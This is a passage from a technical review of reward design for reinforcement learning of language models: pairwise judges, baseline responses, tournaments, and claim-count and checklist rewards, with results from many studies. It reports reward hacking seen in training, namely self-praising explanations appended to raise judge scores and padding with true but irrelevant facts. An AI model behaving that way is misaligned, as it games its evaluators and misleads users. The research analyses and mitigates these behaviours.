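Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles by comparing answers from sets of three models to AlpacaEval requests. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of requests when the three models differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how much the models differed in quality.

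Position bias was one cause of circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order of the answers affected at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of requests. But GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular even when the order made no difference, so it may have been applying different standards to different pairs. Asking it to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but made circular preferences more common, while allowing ties increased both.

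Circular preferences mostly disappeared over a whole benchmark. When GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no case in which model A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. Smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

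Changing the comparison model can change a ranking. GPT-4 Turbo has a higher win rate than GPT-4o when the comparison model is Claude 3 Opus (72% to 68%), but a slightly lower one when it is Llama 3 70B (67% to 68%). Only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 possible comparison models. This figure overstates the effect of non-transitivity, because a one-point difference can easily be due to chance, and saturation can also blur the order of similar models.

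Non-transitivity matters for training because comparing two answers with a baseline response can reverse the judge's preference between them. A judge might focus on accuracy when the baseline response has glaring errors and on coverage when it doesn't. Such a judge could prefer a detailed answer to a short one in a direct comparison, but prefer the short one more often when each is compared with an error-filled baseline response. The policy would then learn to write short answers, as Wang and colleagues' explanation requires. This seems unlikely to be the main cause because GPT-4 Turbo has low rates of non-transitivity, but nobody has measured those rates on the kind of answers Wang and colleagues' judge compared.

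### From ranking models to training one

A baseline that wins or loses every comparison is as uninformative in training as in ranking. The advice to choose a middling model still applies, but "middling" is relative to what is being compared. In training, the answers being compared all come from the current policy, so the baseline response should be about as good as those answers. An answer from the model before training meets this condition at first, but may not later.

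A ranking also needs only a reliable average over hundreds of requests, whereas GRPO compares answers to one question at a time. Even if a comparison model is well matched overall, the answers in a group could all win or all lose on most individual questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could identify the least informative comparison models from only ten requests, and trainers could do the same before they start by counting the groups that contain both wins and losses on a small sample of training questions. They would need to repeat the count during training.

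*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides one fairly direct training test. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long texts, with Qwen-Plus as the judge and a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It varied the source of the baseline responses between runs, kept the responses fixed within each run, and measured writing quality on WritingBench.

| Baseline responses | Score after training |
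|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| The model's own earlier answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| A combined set of the best answers | 82.51 |

Training against the strongest baseline responses left the model worse than it was before. Lei and colleagues attribute this to too few wins early on, which made learning unstable. They also made wins harder to get by always showing the policy's answer second, knowing that judges tend to favour the first.

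The evidence about weak baseline responses is less clear. Lei and colleagues report that the reward quickly saturated when the baseline was the model's own earlier answers. Yet the final score was only 0.18 below the best result, which is less than the variation between repeated evaluations. The policy may have learned most of what it could before the reward saturated. Its starting answers were also respectable, so this run doesn't test the error-filled baselines that Wang and colleagues describe.

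The scores measure writing quality, not the number of supported claims. The baseline responses also differed in style and probably in length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their errors. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once against error-filled baseline responses and once against corrected versions, and count the supported claims in each trained policy's answers. If training against the corrected versions produced more mixed groups but no more supported claims, saturation could not be the whole explanation.

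## Fixed, moving and multiple comparison answers

A baseline response written before training gets easier to beat as the policy improves. Some developers take the baseline from the policy's latest answers so that it improves too. Others keep it fixed to give the policy a stable target, and use several baseline responses to make the reward finer-grained. A third approach compares the policy's answers in a group with each other instead of with an outside answer.

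### A baseline response from the current group

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base on creative and everyday writing, mostly in Chinese. They considered using a good answer from one training step as the baseline response for the next, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon produce better answers. They published no experiment comparing this option with the one they used.

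Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a question, for example 16.
2. The trainer picks one of them at random as the baseline response.
3. The judge compares each answer with the baseline response and gives both a score from 0 to 10.
4. An answer that outscores the baseline response gets an advantage of +1, and any other answer gets −1.

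Unlike GRPO, BRPO doesn't subtract the group mean. Any two answers in a group are equally likely to be the baseline response, so a consistent judge gives +1 and −1 equally often in the long run. The rewards within a single group can still be very uneven. If the trainer picks the worst answer as the baseline, all the others get +1, and the policy learns to repeat even the poor ones.

BRPO therefore drops a question from the batch if:

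|sum of the advantages| ÷ group size > 0.6

With 16 answers, the rule keeps a question only if between 4 and 12 of them beat the baseline response. If the judge ranked the answers consistently, the baseline would have to rank between 5th and 13th, so picking it at random would lead the rule to discard about 44% of questions. This wastes a lot of judging, but the share doesn't change as the policy improves, as it would with a fixed baseline response.

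*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar method. It picks a random answer as the "pivot", compares every other answer with it in both orders, and gives the pivot the average of its scores from those comparisons.

### What made Writing-Zero's answers shorter

Jia and colleagues compared their policy with one trained from the same base model using GRPO and a scalar reward model, which scores one answer at a time. They also tested a model trained on example answers without reinforcement learning.

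| Model | Mean answer length | Mean length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Trained on examples only | 1,251 | 125 |

A redundant explanation is a passage after the requested text that describes how well the text meets the request. Adding one is a form of reward hacking because it can raise the score without improving the writing. These explanations account for about 60% of the difference in length between the first two models. Without them, the scalar-trained policy's answers would still be about 18% longer.

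The random baseline response may have contributed little to this, because Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together. The pairwise judge writes out criteria and a critique before it scores, which may make a closing sales pitch less likely to raise the score. The scalar-trained policy also began to produce gibberish during training, so its average length partly reflects a failed run. A run with the same pairwise judge and a fixed baseline response would separate these causes, but Jia and colleagues did not include one.

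The pairwise judge picked the preferred answer in 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs on two writing test sets, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model, which had much more training data. Yet the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test, against 2.83 for the policy trained with the scalar model. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is evidently a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit it.

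When both methods started from the model trained on examples, the gap narrowed to 3.93 against 3.69. In a human evaluation of 166 answers from these two policies, raters preferred the BRPO version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, a difference small enough that it could be chance, and called the rest equal.

### The argument for a fixed target

*RRC*, the 2026 paper on building rewards from rankings, argues the opposite. An answer might beat six of eight baseline responses early in training. If the baseline responses come from the current policy and improve along with it, the same answer may later beat only three, which halves its reward.

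*RRC* expresses this by splitting the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, into two parts:

gradient = policy improvement + baseline drift

The policy improvement part makes winning answers more likely. The baseline drift part arises because changing the policy also changes the baseline responses. If a fixed reference policy generates the baseline responses, the drift is zero and the reward for a given answer stays the same throughout training. *RRC* concludes that this makes training more stable.

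The argument is weaker than it looks for an algorithm like GRPO, which only compares answers within a group. Suppose one answer beats six baseline responses early on and another beats four, but later they would beat only three and one. Both rewards drop by three, so the difference between them and their advantages stay the same.

Trainers also leave the drift part out of the update, since GRPO treats each reward as a constant. If they included it, the policy could not learn. A policy compared with its own answers wins half the time however good it is, so its average win rate cannot rise and the two parts of the gradient cancel exactly.

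A moving baseline response has two drawbacks. The average reward stays near one half, as it does with comparisons inside a group, so it can't be used to track progress. And if the judge's preferences are circular, the policy could cycle too, switching from one style to another that beats it and eventually back to the first. A fixed set of baseline responses prevents this because each answer then has a fixed expected number of wins.

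### Counting wins over several fixed answers

*RRC*'s main method gives each answer a reward of 0.1 for every fixed baseline response it beats. The main experiments used eight baseline responses and groups of eight answers. For comparison, *RRC* tested a reward based on how many of the other seven answers in its group an answer beats. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers. The first three benchmarks test chat, and the last two test knowledge and maths.

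| Benchmark | 3B judge, fixed answers | 3B judge, within group | 8B judge, fixed answers | 8B judge, within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 35.8 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| WildBench | 56.8 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 55.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 46.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, each method scores higher once, by a margin that could easily be due to chance with 805 questions. On the other benchmarks, fixed answers tend to score higher. Including the runs in which the policy answered without reasoning first and those with a Qwen policy, fixed answers scored higher in 25 of 30 comparisons. But these scores come from only six pairs of training runs, and most of the gaps are under two points. They suggest a small advantage for fixed answers but are far from showing that a moving target is harmful.

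Both counting methods did better than the reward based on the judge's token probabilities, even when that reward used as many judge calls. With the 3B judge, the token-probability reward reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2. How verdicts are converted into a reward therefore matters, as well as their number.

*RRC* also varied the number of fixed answers. Eight or 16 were enough for most of the gain, and with 256 the scores levelled off or fell slightly. *RRC* suggests this is because a very large set contains many near-duplicates, which add little information.

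Comparing each answer with several baseline responses also delays saturation. If the win rate is 95% and the verdicts are independent, all eight answers in a group get the same reward 66% of the time with one baseline response, but only 4% of the time with eight. At a 99% win rate, these figures rise to 92% and 53%.

These figures are optimistic. The verdicts aren't independent, because an answer that beats one weak baseline response will probably beat another. When nearly every comparison is a win, many of the remaining losses are the judge's random mistakes, so rewards can differ within a group without reflecting differences in quality. Varying the quality of the baseline responses helps more than adding more of them, but *RRC* takes all eight from one reference policy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on factual answers, eight responses from the earlier model would probably all have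 been long and full of errors.

*RRC* doesn't test weaker or stronger reference policies, so it can't show how much the quality of the fixed answers matters. It also doesn't report the length of the trained policies' answers, and its AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length, so the policies could have become much wordier or terser without these results showing it.

### Replacing the baseline response in steps

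Lei and colleagues, who trained a model to write long texts, compromised between fixed and moving comparison answers. For each question, they collected answers from the initial policy and four stronger models and had a judge model rank them by quality. Training started with the weakest answer as the baseline. When the policy beat it, the next answer up in the ranking replaced it.

The trained model averaged 84.49 on three writing benchmarks. It scored 83.83 when the training questions came in two fixed stages of difficulty, 83.41 without a schedule, and 82.17 before reinforcement learning. The 0.66-point lead over the two-stage schedule is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations, so it is only weak evidence for the method.

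The method needs one judge call per answer, as it would with a single fixed baseline response. The comparison texts don't depend on the current policy, so they can't drift. The policy's answers are also compared with the strongest texts only after the policy has had some success. Using those texts from the start had made the policy worse.

One weakness is that a single win moves the policy up a step, and later losses never move it back down. A policy with a 20% chance of beating its current baseline response would move up after about five attempts, long before it could win reliably. The steps also run out, so once the policy regularly beats the strongest prepared answer, the reward saturates as it would with any other fixed baseline response.

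### Tournaments within the group

Comparing every pair of answers in a group gives a full ranking, but it takes far more comparisons than a knockout tournament because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

*Tournament-GRPO* (May 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to research a question on the web and write a report. The method randomly sorts eight answers into four pairs, and a judge picks the better answer in each. The judge then compares the four winners in two pairs, and the last two answers in a final. Each win earns one point, so the eight answers receive 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points after seven judge calls.

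A single tournament ranks answers crudely. Half of them get zero, and the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of facing the best in the first round and getting zero too. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore reshuffles the answers, repeats the tournament and adds up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

| Reward method | Judge calls per group of 8 | Training time (hours) | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two |
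|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The training times are for the first pass. Scoring each answer alone took 11.5 hours and averaged 39.0 across five versions, so comparison improved the reports but made training much slower. The extra time may come partly from each tournament round having to wait for the previous one. It doesn't come from the number of calls, since one tournament uses fewer calls than scoring eight answers.

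The scores don't show how many tournaments are best. Each row is a single training run, and three tournaments gave the best result after one pass but the worst after two, which is hard to explain unless chance moves the scores by several points. *Tournament-GRPO* recommends tournaments over comparing every pair, but the evidence that this saves calls is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

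In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of organising comparisons on a model that plans trips. One compared each answer with a single baseline response, which the current policy wrote by always choosing the most likely token. They argue that this shows how far each answer beats the baseline but blurs small differences between the answers. Their own method uses those comparisons only to seed a knockout tournament, so that the best answers don't meet in the early rounds.

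The single baseline response led to a win rate of 27.8% on the test questions, the seeded tournament to 32.5%, and comparing every pair to 32.9%. But almost all of the gap comes from one of the five task types, finding places nearby. On the other four, the averages were 24.4%, 23.2% and 24.5%, in the same order. The test also didn't compare fixed with moving baseline responses, because every method used answers from the current policy.

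In a later test, comparing every pair scored higher than running tournaments. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose team included three of the *Tournament-GRPO* researchers, trained Qwen3-8B with several of these rewards under the same judge in *MatrixReward*. Averaged over four chat and writing benchmarks, *RRC*'s within-group count scored 61.8, a version of Zhang and colleagues' method that compares every pair scored 58.6, and *Tournament-GRPO* scored 57.8. The best method that scored each answer alone was about level with *Tournament-GRPO*, at 57.9. *MatrixReward* does not include fixed baseline responses, so *RRC* remains the only direct comparison of fixed answers with competition inside the group.

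### What each scheme costs

The table gives the number of comparisons per question, with each pair judged in one order only.

| Scheme | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline response | 8 | 16 |
| One random answer from the group | 7 | 15 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout tournament | 14 | 30 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 |
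| Eight fixed baseline responses | 64 | 128 |

Fixed answers need fewer comparisons than the within-group method only when there are fewer than (G − 1)/2 of them, where G is the group size, so at most three for a group of eight. *RRC* presents fixed answers as the more efficient option, but at its own setting they needed 64 comparisons and the within-group method needed 28, mainly because a comparison between two answers from the group counts towards both their rewards.

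Even so, *RRC* reports a shorter total time with fixed answers, 10.6 hours compared with 13.2. The trainer can write them in advance and start judging each new answer without waiting for the rest of its group. Writing the fixed answers took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

Getting better verdicts takes even more compute. *RRC* repeated every comparison eight times and took the majority verdict. With the 8B judge, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 39.4 to 41.3 when answers were compared with fixed answers, and from 38.7 to 40.0 when they were compared within the group. *MatrixReward* compares every pair of answers separately on each of several criteria, which takes 112 calls per group. It averaged 63.0, while a version that judged all the criteria in one call per pair averaged 62.2 with about a quarter of the tokens.

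In a method that needs relatively little compute, Chen and colleagues had the original model write its own answer and then compare the policy's answer with it, all in response to one prompt. This removes the need for separate baseline responses, but it makes the quality of the judging depend on the original model, which has to judge its own answer against the policy's.

### Saturation and preferences that every comparison shares

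When answers in a group are compared with each other, the rewards can't saturate in the usual way, because the answers can't all beat each other. Zhang and colleagues' method also converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, so the GRPO advantages in a group of eight are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

This guarantees a training signal but not a meaningful one. The advantages are the same whether the best answer is far better than the worst or all eight are equally good. If all eight are equally good, the ranking reflects only the judge's random errors and minor preferences, and the policy learns from these as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

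None of these schemes removes a preference that the judge applies in every comparison. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the policy writes four answers of different lengths:

| Answer | Wins over a fixed 250-word answer | Wins over fixed answers of 150, 250 and 350 words | Wins over the rest of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 words | 1 | 2 | 2 |
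| 400 words | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Every column rewards length, and the schemes with more comparisons reward it more precisely. Using a random response from the group as the baseline, or running a tournament, would also favour longer answers. Repeating the comparisons and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because voting only removes errors that vary between verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position bias but not length bias, because it doesn't change which answer is longer.

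Fixed baseline responses limit how much a judge's length bias can lengthen the policy's answers. Once all the policy's answers are longer than 350 words, they beat every fixed answer, and the judge's preference no longer affects training. This saturation prevents endless padding, but it also prevents the policy from learning to add useful detail. When the policy's answers are compared with each other instead, there is always a longest one to reward, so the policy can keep getting wordier indefinitely.

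A judge that prefers answers with fewer errors also soon provides no further training signal when it compares the policy's answers with a fixed, error-filled baseline. If it compared two of the policy's own answers instead, it would still favour the one with fewer doubtful claims.

Comparing answers within the group would therefore be a useful test of Wang and colleagues' result. If their judge favoured more informative answers but the baseline response hid this, comparing a 12-claim answer directly with an 8-claim one would reveal the preference. The number of claims should then rise, unless the accuracy reward outweighs the gain. If the judge instead preferred the shorter answer in such pairs, changing the baseline response would not have helped.

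## Rewarding detail directly

A trainer can reward detail directly, without relying on a judge to notice it, by adding to the reward a count of an answer's supported claims or a score for how many expected facts it contains. Wang and colleagues' claim ratio was a crude version of this because it counted true and false claims alike. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested a more careful version alongside a win term, so their results show what each contributes.

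### Precision, detail and a win in one formula

For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that this also slightly favors longer answers. At 70% precision, an answer with 20 claims scores 0.667 and one with 40 scores 0.683.

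The second term rewards detail, and the weight λ scales it. The term is logarithmic, so each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. With λ = 0.1, the first claim adds 0.069 and the 25th adds 0.004.

In the third term, win is 1 if the answer beats the original model's and 0 otherwise. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the judge. It was instructed to compare the answers' overall quality and how well they followed the question, without letting length affect the verdict or trying to verify facts. Its instructions did not include rewarding detail.

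Counting claims has to be fast enough to use during training. The standard checker, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by extracting and checking claims in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

### What each term changed

Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their imitation-trained Llama with five combinations of weights. The results are averages over the same six question sets, and GPT-4o again judged the win rates.

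| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and win | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
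| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the win term to precision raised the win rate by 11 points, while supported claims fell from 30.0 to 29.0. With λ = 0.01, adding it raised the win rate by 15 points and reduced supported claims from 38.3 to 32.8. The win term therefore protected relevance and general quality but did not add detail. Each configuration was trained only once, so a difference of one claim could be due to chance. The gains in win rate are probably too large to be due to chance, and they appear at both settings of λ.

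The detail term made answers more detailed. With the win term in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. About 71% of the extra claims were supported, close to the share in the rest of the answer, so the added detail wasn't simply made up. But the win rate fell from 54.4% to 45.7%.

Chen and colleagues' main model uses λ = 0, so its 23% gain in detail over the original model came without a detail term in its reward. Rewarding precision alone produced a similar gain.

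### When one more claim raises the reward

The formula shows why a precision reward can lengthen answers. Suppose the policy considers adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported. With λ = 0 and no change in the verdict, the claim raises the expected reward if:

(F + p) ÷ (T + 2) > F ÷ (T + 1), which means p > F ÷ (T + 1)

In other words, a new claim helps if it is more reliable than the answer's existing claims are on average. For an answer with 34 claims, 24 of them supported, the threshold is 24 ÷ 35, or 0.69. With λ = 0.1, a supported claim earns a further 0.1 × log(26 ÷ 25) = 0.004, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger answer gives:

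| Supported claims | All claims | Threshold at λ = 0 | Threshold at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 34 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 33 | 34 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The weak answer resembles the original model's biographies, which had 26% precision. On such subjects, the policy gains by adding a guess with only a 30% chance of being right.

These amounts are small compared with the gain from a win. In the middle row, one more true claim adds 0.009 at λ = 0 and 0.013 at λ = 0.1, while turning a loss into a win adds 0.1. The policy would need about 16 more true claims at λ = 0, or about 10 at λ = 0.1, to gain as much as it would from a win. A win would also offset five extra false claims.

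But an edit that raises the chance of winning by only 10 percentage points is worth 0.01, about the same as one true claim. The win term can therefore influence which claims the policy includes, but it encourages more claims only if the judge prefers fuller answers.

### True facts that don't answer the question

The policy can exceed any of these thresholds by adding statements that are almost certainly true, even if they are irrelevant. Chen and colleagues' model did this when asked who Leon Wildes was, filling its answer with facts about immigration law.

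Suppose the policy can make ten claims about Wildes, of which four are correct. The precision term is 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36. If the policy adds 20 general statements about immigration law and 19 are correct, the precision term rises to 23 ÷ 31, or 0.74. With λ = 0.1, the detail term also rises, from 0.16 to 0.32. The padded answer might lose the comparison, but losing lowers the reward by at most 0.1.

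By this arithmetic, a win term with a weight of 0.1 can't stop the padding that earns the most reward, but it still raised the win rate in both comparisons. It may matter mostly when the answers in a group have similar precision, because the judge's verdict then determines which ones the policy learns from. That could keep the policy from starting to pad.

Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they rebuilt this reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model replied that it had no information on him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Both answers came from a run without the win term, but in the run with the win term, the reward also rose with the number of irrelevant facts.

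It is less clear that training caused the padding. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, but so did up to 46% of those from models trained with other methods. When Amatya and colleagues discarded irrelevant claims, precision on biographies fell by about 4 points for the trained model and 7 for the original. On general factual requests, it fell by 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the original. The language model that labelled relevance also marked too many claims as irrelevant. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

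### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Instead of counting every supported claim, a trainer can count only those that belong in the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a list of such facts for each training question:

1. The original model answers the question eight times.
2. One language model extracts the claims, and another checks them against Wikipedia.
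3. The trainer keeps the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant items. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims to 11.

During training, a small model marks each item as stated, contradicted or missing in the policy's answer. Two parts of the reward come from these marks:

recall = stated ÷ (stated + contradicted + missing)

precision = stated ÷ (stated + contradicted)

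If an answer states six facts from a list of ten, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. The third part of the reward is truthfulness, which also covers claims that aren't on the list. A separate model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the truthfulness reward is the average of these estimates. The best-performing weights were a quarter each for recall and precision and a half for truthfulness. The full reward also includes a small score for general quality and a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens.

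Li and colleagues compared this method, called KLCF, with a simple claim count. Both started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table gives results on LongFact. LongFact's recall score reaches its maximum at 64 supported claims, so the table counts at most 64 per answer.

| Reward | Supported claims | Precision | Win rate against the starting model |
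|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.8 | 76.0% | – |
| Factual precision | 26.0 | 78.0% | 29.6% |
| Factual precision and number of claims | 41.7 | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 42.8 | 78.3% | 79.3% |

Most of the extra detail came from rewarding detail at all. The checklist produced only about one more supported claim than the simple count, though it kept precision 2.6 points higher. On Factory, a harder benchmark, KLCF had slightly higher recall and precision, but the simple count did marginally better on the score that combines them.

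A second set of runs, starting from a Qwen model without instruction training, shows why the truthfulness reward matters. With the checklist parts alone, supported claims on LongFact rose from 39 to 47, while precision fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. With truthfulness alone, precision reached 79.3%, but supported claims rose only to 41 on LongFact and fell by almost half on another benchmark, LongWiki. The full reward raised supported claims on LongFact to 50 and precision to 70.4%.

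These experiments also suggest that a judge can recognise detail when instructed to. After KLCF training, an instruction-tuned Qwen model gave about 44 supported claims per LongFact answer, up from 26, with slightly higher precision. GPT-4.1, which ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, preferred the trained model's answers 97.6% of the time. However, it served only as an evaluator, and the difference in detail was much larger than is typical between answers in a training group.

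KLCF's checklist can contain only facts that the original model stated at least once in eight attempts, so the method encourages the policy to state facts it can already produce, not to learn new ones. Safe but irrelevant statements can still raise the truthfulness average, although they don't improve recall.

### Counting claims against covering key points

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers who ran the win-rate experiment, compared a detail count with a checklist more directly. For the checklist, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover. GPT-OSS-120B then merged the lists into one of at most 25 points and marked each point as required or optional. Required points count for 80% of the coverage score, and optional points add to it only if the answer covers every required point.

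One of the rewards adapted Chen and colleagues' formula by replacing precision with an all-or-nothing accuracy test, setting both λ and μ to 0.1, and counting supported sentences instead of claims. The checklist reward gave half its weight to the same accuracy test and half to coverage. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its sentence counts include unsupported sentences.

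| Reward | Fully supported answers (Qwen / Llama) | Coverage (Qwen / Llama) | Factual sentences (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% / 20.6% | 45.9% / 36.4% | 16.0 / 19.4 |
| Accuracy | 41.2% / 51.2% | 33.4% / 16.3% | 11.7 / 8.6 |
| Accuracy, detail count and win | 30.8% / 49.6% | 41.8% / 22.3% | 19.9 / 8.9 |
| Accuracy and checklist | 25.8% / 49.9% | 48.0% / 45.7% | 23.0 / 17.3 |
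| Checklist | 9.7% / 14.9% | 54.6% / 52.8% | 36.0 / 34.5 |

With Llama, the detail count and win term together barely changed the number of factual sentences, while the checklist nearly doubled it without making answers less reliable. With Qwen, the detail count restored the lost factual sentences. The checklist added even more, but fewer answers were fully supported.

*From Refuse to Richness* says the checklist works better because it specifies which content is missing. But the checklist also had a much larger weight relative to accuracy. Under the detail count, passing the accuracy test is worth 1, and doubling the supported sentences from 9 to 18 adds 0.064. Under the checklist reward, passing is worth 0.5, and raising the share of required points covered from 40% to 80% adds 0.16. Relative to accuracy, the checklist's incentive is five times as strong, so a larger weight on the detail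 count might have closed some of the gap.

The checklist's benefit for Llama also came almost entirely from questions with a supplied document. On biographies with a reference text, the number of factual sentences rose from about 6 under the detail count to 31 under the checklist. On LongFact, both rewards produced about 17. The model worked from memory there, and the checklist could specify what to include but couldn't supply facts the model didn't know.

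### Coverage without padding

A policy can also pad its answers to satisfy a checklist. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, with coverage as its only reward. Its answers became nearly four times as long. In one answer about coughs caused by allergies, the model several times signed off as "Qwen" and then started answering again.

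Their remedy, FORK, adds a precision score. A grader splits the answer into units of about one sentence and decides whether each unit is both correct and necessary. To measure necessity, each checklist item has one credit to share equally among the units that address it. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of a credit. The grader then sets a minimum credit for the answer, and units below it count as unnecessary. The reward is:

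reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two scores, and a larger β gives coverage more weight. If an answer covers 60% of the checklist and eight of its ten sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.69. Adding ten sentences of filler halves the precision and lowers the reward to 0.48, while a reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.6. If the policy instead adds two useful sentences that raise coverage to 70%, the reward rises to 0.76.

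Ryu and colleagues also tested a win-rate reward, for which a judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judge considered checklist coverage, necessity and correctness. GPT-5.4 evaluated all the trained models on new medical questions.

| Reward | Coverage | Necessary and correct sentences | Length relative to the original model | Win rate against the original model |
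|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Win rate | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The win-rate reward did increase coverage here, from 13.4% to 22.8% on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. FORK raised it to 25.2% with answers about as long as those from the win-rate reward. Unlike in the December 2025 experiment, the judge's criteria included coverage, and no separate accuracy reward pushed the answers to become shorter. A win-rate reward can therefore encourage fuller answers under the right conditions.

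With β = 1.25, FORK matched the 35.8% coverage of the coverage-only reward in answers less than half as long. With a simple average of the scores instead of the harmonic mean, coverage reached only 26.2%, because the policy could make up for missing content with high precision.

Telling the grader to penalise padding worked much less well. Ryu and colleagues added two items to every checklist, requiring all content to be necessary and correct, but these were a small part of a long list. Answers were still about 3.5 times their original length and won only 4.3% of comparisons.

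FORK didn't make the answers more factual than the original model's. GPT-5.4 rated their factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 before training. The method has no step for looking up evidence, so its correctness score depends largely on the grader's existing knowledge.

### What a checklist can demand and what it costs

A pairwise comparison can't penalise an omission that both answers share. If the policy's biography and the baseline response both leave out the subject's education, neither loses because of it. A checklist with an item for education would lower the policy's reward for the omission, whatever the baseline response contains.

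A checklist also separates answers that would get the same verdict in a pairwise comparison. An answer that covers three of ten items scores 0.3 and one that covers five scores 0.5, even if both would lose to an excellent baseline response or beat a poor one. Adding facts about immigration law wouldn't raise the score of an answer about Leon Wildes's life, because they wouldn't match any item on the list.

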